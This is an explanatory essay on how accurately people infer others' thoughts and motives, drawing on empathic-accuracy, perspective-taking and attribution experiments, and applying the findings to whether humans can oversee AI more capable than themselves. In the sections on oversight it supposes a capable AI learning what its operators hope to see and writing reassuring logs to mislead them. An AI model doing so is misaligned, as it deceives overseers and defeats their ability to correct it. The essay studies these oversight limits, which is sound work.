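# How well people infer others' motives, and what this means for overseeing AI more capable than they are

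## The question, and the argument from reading people to overseeing AI

People explain and predict one another's behaviour by inferring motives. A motive is the goal or reason that explains why someone acted, and a single act often fits several. Suppose a woman has been staying with a friend, and he offers to drive her to the airport. The drive would look the same whether he was fond of her, owed her a favour, wanted an hour to talk in the car, or wanted to make sure she left.

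Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, used a drive like this one to separate predicting someone's actions from predicting their outcome, which everyday talk about predicting people does not distinguish. The passenger does not know the roads, so she cannot predict what the driver will do at the next junction, but she can predict before she gets into the car that they will reach the airport. She would be just as confident if his house were in another district and every turn were different. Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, made the same distinction in chess. To guess Garry Kasparov's next move, he could only look for the best move he could see, and he would guess the same move for a weaker grandmaster in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only the probability he gives to Kasparov winning. A commenter on the post replied that none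 of this is mysterious, since a thermostat works the same way: anyone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on. In all these cases, the forecaster knows the goal and has reason to think the person or device can achieve it.

The passenger could predict her friend's turns and destination without knowing why he is driving her. He might like her, or he might want her gone. His motive begins to matter when circumstances change. If the airline cancels her flight, he will take her home again if he likes her, but find her a hotel if he wanted her gone.

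### Testing whether people read each other correctly

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the capacity to attribute thoughts, knowledge and intentions to others. Knowing that someone has this capacity doesn't tell us how often their attributions are right. That is a question of interpersonal accuracy, which Hall, Schmid Mast and West define in *Accurate interpersonal perception* as accurate judgement about any verifiable characteristic of a person. This definition is hard to apply to motives because they are hard to verify.

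Any test of accuracy needs a criterion, a defensible rule for which answers count as correct. In a study of lying, the researcher knows who lied. In much of the work on emotion, the researcher tells someone which emotion to pose and counts that emotion as the right answer. Other researchers film the faces of people looking at disturbing or pleasant pictures, then ask judges what those people were looking at or feeling. Some use the majority opinion of a group of observers, a criterion Hall and colleagues call debatable. To study thoughts, researchers often record a conversation, play it back to one of the speakers, and ask what he was thinking at particular moments. Empathic accuracy is how closely another person's guess matches that report.

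A person's own report is usually the only evidence of their motives that a researcher can get, and it is a weak standard. The friend who wants his guest gone is unlikely to say so. He may have forgotten what he was thinking by the time anyone asks, and people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons even when they try to be honest. Scoring against self-reports therefore gives higher marks to judges who believe a flattering self-description than to those who see through it. Hall and colleagues accept that agreement with the person's own account is only one of several working definitions of accuracy. They recommend combining criteria where possible, for instance by adding reports from friends and family.

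A fair test also needs a baseline, the score someone could get without reading the individual. If nine in ten hosts offer lifts out of friendliness, a judge who always answers "friendliness" is right 90% of the time without understanding any individual host.

Psychology learned this from a test that Rosalind Dymond published in 1949, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* describes in detail. Two people met briefly, then each rated themselves and the other on six traits, such as self-confidence and friendliness, and guessed how the other would fill in the same form. Dymond took a close match between guesses and ratings as a sign of empathy, but Lee Cronbach showed in 1955 that the match could have other causes. A judge who believed that Harvard graduates are self-confident would score well on a Harvard graduate if the stereotype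 happened to be true, and two people who both tended to tick the middle of every scale would appear to understand each other perfectly. The traits also overlapped, so a lucky guess about self-confidence could make a guess about leadership right too. A true stereotype is still useful for practical prediction, but predicting well from one is no evidence that the judge can read someone it doesn't fit.

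The remaining ingredient is a measure of confidence. Calibration is the match between how sure a judge is and how often the judge is right. Someone who claims 90% certainty but is right 60% of the time is poorly calibrated. For a supervisor, calibration can matter more than accuracy, because a supervisor who wrongly thinks she knows won't ask the questions or keep the records that she would if she knew she was guessing.

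### From people to machines

An overseer is a person or group responsible for judging whether an AI system's conduct is acceptable and for correcting it when it isn't. The argument that overseers will fail with a system far more capable than they are has four premises.

1. People infer each other's motives with limited accuracy and too much confidence.
2. What accuracy they have rests on similarity and on being told, and an AI may supply neither.
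3. A far more capable system finds strategies its overseers would not think of, and models them better than they model it.
4. Oversight depends on anticipating those strategies.

The conclusion is that such oversight fails. Premises 3 and 4 alone are enough to reach it. The two psychological premises rule out the possibility that an overseer who cannot foresee what a system will do could still infer its motives and guard against them.

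According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of work by William Ickes, the psychologist who developed the playback method, people score 25–35% at inferring others' thoughts and are poor judges of their own mind-reading ability. Raters grade how similar each guess is to the reported thought, so these scores do not mean that people are wrong about each other two times in three.

Work on delegation supports the claim about similarity and being told. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out that managers rely heavily on channels nobody designs. Through training and working life, a subordinate has already learned most of what his manager would want. She can also ask him whether he understands why a task matters, and correct him in conversation if he doesn't. An AI agent (a system that plans and carries out many steps towards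 a goal with little supervision) has had no such professional upbringing, and nobody can guarantee that talking to it will change its underlying dispositions.

Yudkowsky goes much further in *AGI Ruin*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publication that lists reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He holds that an AI does not think in the concepts people use and is alien "on a staggering scale". In a reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this wildly overconfident and finds it plausible that AI systems will learn much of how to think by predicting humans. Premise 2 could still hold if Christiano is right, because a system that has learned human patterns of thought may lack a shared history with its overseers, or any reason to answer them candidly.

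The usual term for the claim about unforeseen strategies is cognitive uncontainability. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as people's inability to effectively imagine or search the options open to an AI. In the strong form, people might not recognise the AI's solution even if someone showed it to them, much as a person of the 11th century could study the blueprint of an air conditioner and not see why the air comes out cold. The condition holds only in rich domains, where further searching keeps turning up better options, and noughts and crosses is too small to qualify. Human psychology is rich, according to Arbital. The second half of premise 3 comes from this, because a system with a good model of its operators could work out which results they hope to see and arrange to show them.

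### The case that prediction is the basic problem

The worry is older than the present field. Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that learning machines may develop strategies at rates that baffle their programmers, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described in 1993 an "opaque wall across the future" beyond which writers could not extrapolate. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites both and offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

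The proof is valid only for someone who could predict every decision unaided. A weak chess player can often predict that a master will take an available checkmate, but this doesn't make them a master. Yampolskiy limits the result to precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and accepts that statistical forecasts can beat chance. His practical examples are similar to the airport drive, in that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not know which moves their programs would choose but expected them to try to win. He concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but that safer AI is still worth pursuing. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) uses the same proof as part of a broader argument that people cannot control AI.

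Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the boldest claim of this kind in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest. They argue that predicting AI systems, especially those more intelligent than people, is the most fundamental problem in AI safety and may be unsolvable. They put alignment second because nobody can know that a system shares human values without knowing what states of the world it will work towards.

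They consider the objection that knowing an AI's goals should be enough. Nobody needs to predict the next move of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, so long as they know that the move brings it closer to winning. They agree that safety does not require predicting every output, but they deny that anyone has the knowledge of goals that the objection assumes. If a goal is just a summary of what a system tends to do, then using the goal to predict the behaviour is circular. If training instilled the goal, overseers cannot be sure which goal it instilled. For example, a robot that learned to find a red square in a maze might, once outside with a pot of paint, start painting the ground red. They accept that engineers could in principle write the goal in by hand, but see no sign of anyone building general AI that way. Their "prediction problem" is therefore about outcomes, and it is hard because predicting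 outcomes in new circumstances requires knowing the motive. This difficulty does not arise when predicting that Kasparov will win at chess, because we know from the rules what he is trying to do.

They argue that the problem may have no solution because no intelligent system can know with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. If a fairly simple procedure could predict whether a very intelligent system will behave safely, the system could run the procedure on itself and learn the result in advance, so no such procedure exists. They offer no deeper proof of the starting assumption, which they ask readers to find intuitive. They also concede that the argument rules out only certainty. People often predict their own decisions with fair confidence, so the argument doesn't rule out a procedure that gives probabilities.

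They doubt that probabilities are enough when the stakes are this high, unless the margin of error can itself be proven. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem, a result in control theory which they take to mean that a controller must mirror the structure of whatever it controls. A controller for an advanced AI would then be about as complex as the AI, and people would need to predict its behavior just as much. The thermostat makes that last step doubtful, because it holds a room at 20°C while representing almost nothing about the room.

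### Whether overseers need to predict at all

The most general reply is that people cannot foresee the strategies of a more capable system, but oversight does not depend on foreseeing them. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* describes meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, which involves no forecasting. Similarly, the airport passenger does not know the route, but she can read a sign for the wrong motorway and tell the driver to turn round.

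That works if she notices in time and he can still turn round. Agents may act faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, and the same paper warns that kill switches and rollbacks may be useless against irreversible actions. AI systems have also become harder to watch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) contrasts older software, which gave its users a single prediction or risk score to check, with language models that write long texts with no single right answer, and with agents that take many steps out of sight.

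Baum and colleagues respond by having people do much of the work before and after the agent acts. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour, far too many for her to approve one by one. She writes down rules and values for it and specifies when it must pass a message to her. Later she reads its logs and revises the rules. A rule against disclosing unpublished results covers disclosures by routes she never imagined. She still has to think of confidentiality beforehand, but foreseeing kinds of harm is less work than foreseeing every way an agent might cause them. The scheme is weakest when premise 3 applies most strongly, since an agent that modelled her well enough could write logs to reassure her.

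Overseers can also avoid relying on prediction by checking the finished work. Christiano argues that in almost every area of research and development, verifying a result is much easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on scalable oversight (methods meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems), Leike makes the same claim about academic research, including alignment research. An audience member gave the clear example of a digital signature, which anyone can verify but which is very hard to forge without the secret key. Yudkowsky rejects the analogy for the plans that would matter most, because they take effect in a world that people only partly understand. He thinks that if people can follow all of a plan's effects beforehand, the system that produced it is much weaker than they are in that field.

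Economists have long studied delegation between principals, who hire, and agents, who act for them and know things the principals do not. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that this research has not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet predict only modest losses. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing abler ministers.

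In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the claim and concluded that the findings do not transfer easily, because economists have studied situations very unlike the ones that worry people about AI. One difference bears on premise 3. In the standard economic model, the principal cannot see which action the agent takes but knows every action the agent could take.

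## Experiments on reading thoughts and feelings

Much of the evidence on how well people read each other's passing thoughts comes from William Ickes's playback method, which he described in an interview with Adrian Bye. Ickes filmed two people talking in a laboratory. Each then watched the recording in a separate room, stopped it wherever they remembered having a distinct thought or feeling, and wrote it down. On a second viewing, the recording stopped at the moments the other person had picked, and each wrote down a best guess at what the other had been thinking or feeling.

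Independent raters compare every guess with the thought the other person reported. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021), raters gave 0 if the content was different and 3 if the guess captured the gist with nothing missing and nothing wrong. Researchers average the raters' scores and express the result as a share of the maximum. They call the person guessing the perceiver and the other person the target. In a second version of the method, the perceivers took no part in the conversation, so hundreds of them can guess the same thoughts.

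In an invented example, Daniel tells a stranger, Ruth, about his new job, then reports five thoughts he had during the conversation. The first is that he dreads the commute in winter. Ruth guesses that he was thinking about how long the journey takes, and three raters give her 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2.33. The second is that he was worried because he had forgotten her name. Ruth guesses that he felt awkward because the conversation had stalled. She is right about the discomfort but wrong about its cause, and the raters give her 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67. Her other three guesses score 0. She has 3 points out of a possible 15, so her empathic accuracy is 20%.

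Ickes also gives 20% as the average for two strangers. A perceiver could score 20% by catching one of Daniel's thoughts perfectly and missing the other four, or by coming vaguely close to three of them.

Ickes told Bye that close friends average about 30%, and married couples score the same or slightly higher. Epley, in *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want*, an excerpt from his book *Mindwise*, quotes him as saying both groups score up to 35%. The baseline is about 5%, roughly what people can score from the general theme of a conversation and stereotypes about the other person. Ickes finds an apparent ceiling of around 60%.

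Scores can also fall well below the strangers' average. Hodges and Kezer showed 326 White American undergraduates clips of interviews with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East, and the students averaged 9%. The researchers suggest that the students were unfamiliar with the men's experiences, that some had trouble with the men's accents, and that some may have avoided guesses that could look prejudiced.

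### Where accuracy comes from

Words matter most when people infer others' thoughts and feelings, though Hodges recalls that in 25 years of conversations about this research, people repeatedly asked her about body language and never about words. In one experiment that she and Kezer describe, some perceivers watched a full recording, some only heard it, and others saw the picture with the sound filtered so that they could not make out the words. The listeners did about as well as those who watched the full recording, and both groups did clearly better than those who could not make out the words. Hall and Schmid Mast found the same pattern in 2007. They also included a group who had only a typed transcript, and these readers did worse than the listeners but better than people who watched the video in silence.

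Hodges and Kezer also measured how closely each guess followed what the man had been saying aloud. Perceivers who stuck closer to his words were more accurate. Unsurprisingly, this helped when a man was voicing his thoughts, like the one who said he was trying to think of a word in English and reported thinking about a word in English. It also helped, though less, when the men were thinking about something other than what they were saying, which was most of the time. The match between what they said and what they thought averaged only 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3.

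Much of friends' advantage over strangers seems to come from knowing what the speaker's words refer to. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) reviews one of the earliest playback studies, which traced the advantage to shared knowledge. When the speaker mentioned some other place and time, friends could fill in the missing details better than strangers, who could not. Friends do not always keep this advantage when the speaker is talking to somebody else. Closeness can even make people less accurate. In one study of couples, people became worse at reading their partners when a discussion of how attractive the partner found others threatened the relationship.

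People who know nothing about an individual can rely on what they believe about the person's group. In *Reading Between the Minds*, a 2012 study by Lewis and colleagues, 161 people guessed the thoughts of women who had recently had their first child. Guesses that better fitted the stereotype of a new mother (short of sleep, in love with the baby) tended to be more accurate, particularly when the woman's actual thought also fitted the stereotype.

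Hodges and Kezer expected more stereotyped guesses about Middle Eastern men to be less accurate, because they assumed that American students' stereotypes of them would be hostile and wrong. They asked 60 other students what a stereotypical Middle Eastern man would think in answer to each interview question, then scored the perceivers' guesses against the themes in those students' answers. Again, the more stereotyped guesses were more accurate. The stereotypes were milder than the researchers had feared. When eight assistants later classified the 61 themes, only 18 came out as negative, and many of the themes could have described almost anyone, such as fond memories of playing with friends as a child.

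This benefit seems to come from knowing something rather than nothing, and is no reason to recommend stereotyping as a technique. In an unpublished experiment that Hodges and Kezer cite, telling perceivers to use their stereotypes did not make them more accurate. False beliefs about a group make people less accurate. Ickes found that men who abused their wives tended to believe that women are constantly thinking critical, rejecting thoughts about men. When these men watched a distressed woman talk to a therapist about her marriage, they inferred her thoughts and feelings much less accurately than other husbands did.

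Research on reputation shows how much accuracy can differ between Cronbach's two kinds of knowledge, of people in general and of an individual. Epley describes an analysis of experiments in which members of a group predicted how the others would rate them on traits such as intelligence and friendliness. Some had met only once and others had lived together. Their predictions correlated .55 with the group's average rating of them, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which is about as strong as the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights. The correlation with particular members' ratings was only .13, so people who had a fair idea of their overall reputation had almost no idea who thought well of them and who didn't.

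Two studies disagree about whether accuracy depends more on the thought being inferred than on the person inferring it. Lewis and colleagues separated the variation in accuracy into differences among perceivers, among targets, and among the thoughts of a single target. Differences among thoughts were the largest part, so a perceiver's score depended more on how easy the thought was to infer than on who was guessing. Hodges and Kezer did not replicate this result. They found that thoughts and perceivers each accounted for about 11% of the variation and targets for 8%. The remaining 70% or so came from the pairing of a particular perceiver with a particular thought, and from error.

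Neither study gives much support to the idea of a master mind-reader. Perceivers differed in accuracy, but Hodges and colleagues note that this could reflect how much they knew or cared about the kind of person they were watching. Few personality traits reliably go with high scores, and few kinds of training raise scores. Feedback may be an exception, since Ickes reports that telling perceivers how they were doing raised their accuracy with a particular target by about 10% in a single session.

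### Imagining another's view, and asking for it

The usual advice for understanding someone is to put yourself in their shoes, which psychologists call perspective taking. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described a set of tests to 336 people and asked whether perspective taking would make test-takers more accurate. About 68% thought it would, 16% thought it would make them less accurate, and 16% expected no difference.

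The researchers then ran 25 experiments. The first 15 mostly used standard tests with strangers. People named the emotion in a photograph of a face or a posture, chose the word that best described a pair of eyes, told real smiles from fake ones, or judged whether a speaker was lying. The next nine were closer to ordinary life. People predicted which activities their partner enjoyed, which jokes or films a new acquaintance would like, or what the other side thought after a simulated performance review. In every experiment, the researchers told some participants to adopt the other person's point of view and gave a control group no such instruction.

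Across all 25 experiments, people who tried perspective taking were slightly less accurate than the control group, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individual scores vary). In the first experiment, they identified an average of 17.9 of 24 faces correctly, compared with 19.1 for the control group. The loss was not consistent across experiments. On the fake-smile test, perspective taking significantly lowered accuracy in one experiment and significantly raised it when the researchers repeated the experiment. Telling people to think hard, to trust their intuition, or to copy the target's expression did not significantly raise accuracy either.

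The participants tried to follow the instructions. In the first 15 experiments, those told to take the other person's perspective worked more slowly, found the task harder and said they had tried harder to do so. They also became less self-centred. In one task, Vicki puts her violin in a blue box and goes outside, and her sister moves it to a red one. Readers know the violin is in the red box, so they tend to overestimate the chance that Vicki will look there. Taking her perspective reduced this overestimate.

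Relying less on one's own view when judging what others think improves accuracy only when they see things differently. Spouses often agree, and a 1987 study by Hoch found that married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had given their own answers every time. People who stop assuming agreement have to form another belief about what the other person thinks, and Eyal and colleagues found that these beliefs were no more accurate. This problem didn't show up in earlier research because it used cases where the two sides were known to disagree, such as buyers and sellers. In those cases, anything that makes people assume agreement less often will improve their accuracy, even if they have learned nothing about the other person.

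The task already required the control groups to think about another person's mind, so the experiments don't show whether perspective taking helps someone who would otherwise forget to consider the other person. For instance, it might prompt a politician to recall what she knows about the voters, though it wouldn't make her knowledge more accurate.

The last experiment compared perspective taking with perspective getting, which means asking and listening. Its 104 couples had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris", on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about either all 20 statements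 or half of them. The partners then filled in their answers in separate places.

| What the predictor did first | Exact predictions out of 20 | Exact predictions the predictor believed |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy (control) | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined a day in the partner's life | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 |
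| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Even after hearing an answer to every statement, people predicted fewer than half of the answers exactly, partly because they had to turn their partners' verbal answers into numbers. The correlation between predicted and actual answers, which takes near misses into account, was .50 in the control group, .39 after perspective taking, and .81 after asking about every statement.

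Participants who had asked about half the statements were more accurate than the control group on that half, but not on the rest. The questionnaire's designers had chosen statements whose answers don't predict each other, which made this result likely. When a person's views are more closely related, a few good questions should reveal more of them.

The control group still knew something about their partners as individuals. Their predictions of their partners' answers were off by 1.46 points on average, compared with 1.77 if they had just given their own opinions. The perspective takers were off by 1.71, which is hardly better than assuming their partner agreed with them about everything.

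### Confidence

Epley reports in his book that couples in the control group got 4.9 of the 20 answers exactly right and believed they had got 12.6. He gives 2.85 as the score expected from picking at random among the seven options. Exact matches are a strict test, but the researchers had asked the couples to estimate their number of exact matches, so the estimates can be compared directly with the scores.

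Predictors who thought they had more answers right were not significantly more accurate. Those who had asked their partners were not markedly more confident than the rest, even though their partners had in effect told them the answers beforehand.

In an earlier experiment in the series, familiarity raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. Eyal and colleagues had people predict how their partner and a stranger they had just met would each answer 21 such statements. In the control group, people got 3.4 of the stranger's answers right, when random picking would give 3, and believed they had got 8.3 right. For their partners, they got 4.6 right, about one more than for the stranger, but believed they had got 13.4 right, about five more.

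People slightly underestimated their own scores on the standard tests with photographs and short videos, except when judging lies. But they were strongly overconfident when predicting the tastes and opinions of someone they had met or lived with. Eyal and colleagues suspect that familiarity made the task feel easier.

People are not much better at judging their ability in general. *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others' Feelings?* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2019) combined six studies with 1,347 participants and found a correlation of .20 between how much people said they considered others' points of view and how well they recognised emotions. Such self-reports therefore give a little information about people's skill, but far too little to pick out those who read emotions well.

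### Whether everyday skill is better than the tests suggest

These experiments may measure the wrong thing. Zaki and Ochsner (2011), in *Reintegrating the Study of Accuracy Into Social Cognition Research*, call people "consummate experts" at reading the mental states behind others' behaviour. They describe research that judges accuracy by whether it serves the relationship. For example, a teacher's students need to know how strictly he marks, but not how much he loves banjo music. Ickes's raters would take points off Ruth for missing Daniel's thought about lunch, even though she didn't need to know it in her dealings with him.

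The most artificial tests often make people look the most accurate, which weakens the form of the objection that blames artificial tasks. Participants in Israelashvili and colleagues' study averaged between 55% and 73% on three standard tests, which used photographs or short clips, mostly of actors posing emotions. These figures are not directly comparable with Ickes's, because the tests offer a list of answers to choose from. The test that shows pairs of eyes offers four words for each, so guessing would score 25%. Still, the actors' faces were probably easier to read than most. Zaki and Ochsner themselves point out that such clear expressions are rare outside emotion studies and tourist photographs, and that people in the grip of strong feeling often show only subtle signs of it.

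The point about relevance is better supported. In two of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, couples predicted how much their partner liked 37 activities, including bowling, visiting family and washing the dishes. People who live together have practical reasons to know these things. In the control groups, predicted and actual ratings correlated at .64 in one experiment and .68 in the other, compared with .33 to .50 when couples predicted opinions. Some of this may be knowledge of people in general, since it takes no special insight to guess that a partner prefers seeing family to doing the dishes. The couples were still overconfident, believing they had predicted between 21 and 24 of the 37 ratings exactly when they had predicted about 12.

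In everyday life, people can also ask and tell each other what they think, which Hodges and colleagues note is much more efficient than working it out from cues and is what people normally rely on. A speaker who notices a misunderstanding can correct it. In most of the experiments, the perceiver has to answer without asking anything. When Eyal and colleagues let people ask questions for five minutes, accuracy rose sharply. So people probably understand each other better in daily life than their test scores suggest, but much of the difference comes from talking.

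Everyday experience may also make people look more skilled than they are. Hodges and colleagues point out that a wrong guess about someone's thoughts usually goes unnoticed unless the guesser mentions it or acts on it. A man can believe for years that his wife enjoys the opera if she never tells him otherwise.

Asking people what they think is only as reliable as their answers, and the couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment had little reason to lie about whether they would like a year in Paris.

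## Experiments on judging why people act and when they are lying

Those couples were predicting opinions, but judging a motive requires choosing between explanations of an act. A host who drives his guest to the airport may be generous, or his wife may have told him to. Psychologists use the term "attribution" for this choice, and since the 1960s many have suspected that people give too much weight to character and too little to circumstances.

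### Character and circumstance

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 Duke University students a short essay about Castro's Cuba and asked them to estimate what its writer really thought of Castro. Some read a defence of the regime and others a criticism. The writer was supposedly a University of North Carolina student answering an exam question. Some readers saw a question that let him choose a side, and the rest saw one that told him which side to take.

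Readers recorded their estimates on ten items, with total scores from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable). Jones and Harris then repeated the experiment with new students. This time they presented the essay as a draft speech by a college debater, whose team adviser had either assigned him a side or let him choose.

| Side the author took | Exam, free choice | Exam, assigned | Debate, free choice | Debate, assigned |
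|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Castro | 59.6 | 44.1 | 57.7 | 41.3 |
| Against Castro | 17.4 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 23.7 |
| Difference | 42.2 | 21.2 | 34.8 | 17.6 |

If the author had no choice of side, his essay is weak evidence of his opinion, and readers should give much the same estimate of that opinion whichever side he took. In both experiments, assigning the side only halved the difference between readers' estimates for the two sides, compared with when the author chose. Readers had noticed that the side was assigned. When Jones and Harris asked how much choice the debater assigned to defend Castro had been given, the average answer was 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers had to write an assigned speech themselves before judging the debater's, but this did not systematically change their estimates.

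Readers also gave little weight to disobedience, even though it should be revealing about a debater's views. A debater who was told to attack Castro but wrote a balanced speech got an average rating of about 40, roughly the same as a debater who was told to defend Castro and did so.

In a third experiment, people listened to tape-recorded speeches for and against racial segregation, given by a speaker with a Northern or Southern accent. They heard the experimenter hand him a list of ready-made arguments, so they had less reason to think he had come up with them himself. They still attributed the views in the speech to him, whether or not he had chosen his side.

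It is harder to say that the readers were wrong, because the author was fictional and had no true attitude to compare with their estimates. Jones and Harris instead compared the estimates with what a rational judge would conclude. They suggest that the content of a speech may carry some information, since a debater who argues fluently for Castro may have had practice. They conclude that people do allow for circumstances, but perhaps less than they should. Researchers have replicated the effect for over 30 years, according to Carleton College's *Factors Possibly Contributing to Findings of Correspondence Bias*, a page of course notes. One explanation listed there is that people assume the essay reflects the author's views and need mental effort to revise that assumption.

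### How people explain intentional acts

In 1972 Jones and Richard Nisbett made the broader claim that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by lasting traits. Textbooks came to treat this as fact. Malle, Knobe and Nelson dispute it in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, partly because of Malle's meta-analysis of 173 studies. The average difference between people explaining themselves and people explaining others was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. It fell to zero when he corrected for possible publication bias, the tendency of positive results to get published more easily. The predicted difference appeared for bad events but reversed for good ones, which looks more like self-flattery than a general habit of explanation.

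The 20 studies that let people explain behaviour in their own words came closer to the old claim, with a difference of 0.32. Malle and colleagues therefore used that method in their own experiments, to test the claim under the most favourable conditions. They also tested an alternative, because they think people don't explain behaviour by dividing person from situation.

On this account, people first decide whether a behaviour was intentional. If it was not, they look for a cause. For example, Anne was nervous about her test results because she wanted to do well. If it was intentional, they usually look for the agent's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires on which she based her decision to act. For example, Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well. Both explanations use the words "because she wanted to do well", but only the second implies that she thought about what to do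 and chose to do it.

Sometimes people explain an action by what led to the agent's reasons, which Malle and colleagues call the causal history. If Kim did not vote, "she thought that none of the candidates was trustworthy" gives her reason, and "she is lazy" gives causal history. Kim may well be lazy, but her laziness was not a reason she considered when deciding not to vote.

Malle and colleagues classified more than 8,000 explanations from over 1,300 people in nine studies. People explaining their own acts gave more reasons and less causal history (the background to those reasons) than observers did, a difference of 0.69 standard deviations. When observers did give reasons, they favoured desires over beliefs more than people explaining their own acts did, by 0.40 standard deviations. The two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations in whether they cited the person or the situation,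 which was the traditional contrast between them. Stable traits made up only 5% of all explanations.

Observers probably favor desires because they are easier to infer than beliefs. A desire often shows in the act itself or follows from what most people want in that position, while a belief depends on what the person happened to notice or hear. The airport guest can easily guess that her host wants to be helpful, but she is less likely to guess that he is driving her because he thinks the trains are on strike. If he is wrong about the strike, knowing only his desire would not let her predict what he will do when he finds out.

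Knowing the agent helped in only one of the two studies that tested it, where close observers cited as many beliefs as the agents did. In another study, Malle and colleagues asked strangers to make the agent look good. These strangers gave an average of 1.81 reasons, compared with 1.04 from strangers without that instruction and 1.79 from the agents themselves. They had no special knowledge of the agents, so they must have inferred the extra reasons or made them up. The researchers counted types of explanation and did not score whether the explanations were true.

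Jones and Harris's result still holds after Malle's meta-analysis, because the two address different questions. Malle compared how observers and agents explain behavior, whereas the essay experiment showed that observers gave too little weight to a constraint they knew about. The meta-analysis does contradict the idea that people see others as collections of traits. People mostly look for a goal behind someone's behavior, and they can overlook the fact that somebody else set it.

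### People's knowledge of their own reasons

Agents give more reasons than observers do, but Malle and colleagues do not settle why. Agents may remember what they decided and why, or they may cite reasons to look rational. An older series of experiments suggests that these reasons often do not come from memory.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by at a stall judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected them, nearly all said no, usually with a worried glance.

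In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Learning the pairs doubled how often students gave the answers the researchers were trying to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students could still recall the pairs, but they said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

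People also report influences that had no effect. Students watched a short documentary while someone ran a power saw in the corridor. The noise did not detectably change their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. In a much older experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Many thought of swinging one like a pendulum soon after Maier casually brushed against it and set it moving. If he had earlier twirled a weight on a cord, which was a useless hint, they credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped.

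Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked why they acted or felt as they did, they work out what would plausibly make someone respond that way, rather than remembering how they decided. A noisy saw, for example, is a plausible reason for disliking a film. If so, people should be right about themselves when the real cause is a plausible one, and outsiders should do just as well by guessing.

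Nisbett and a colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested this. Women read versions of a job application that differed in five details, including whether the applicant was physically attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other participants, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would influence their judgment. Because the details varied, the researchers could calculate how much each one had actually influenced the ratings.

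For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated .94 with the real influences, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. The readers' reports were much less accurate for the other ratings, correlating −.31 with the real influences for how much they liked her, .14 for how sympathetic she seemed, and .11 for how flexible she seemed. The outsiders did no better or worse on any of these ratings. Readers and outsiders agreed closely with each other on all four ratings, with correlations from .77 to .99.

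Nisbett and Wilson made several concessions. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A student who credited his mother's washing powder may have been naming a real cause, and even the more important one, since the word pair could have made the difference without being enough on its own. The experiments also don't rule out that people could observe their own thinking, for instance if someone trained them and interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

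Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the statistics were unsuitable. A reanalysis of the job-application experiment found clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them. The original correlations are also fragile, because each compares averages for only five details.

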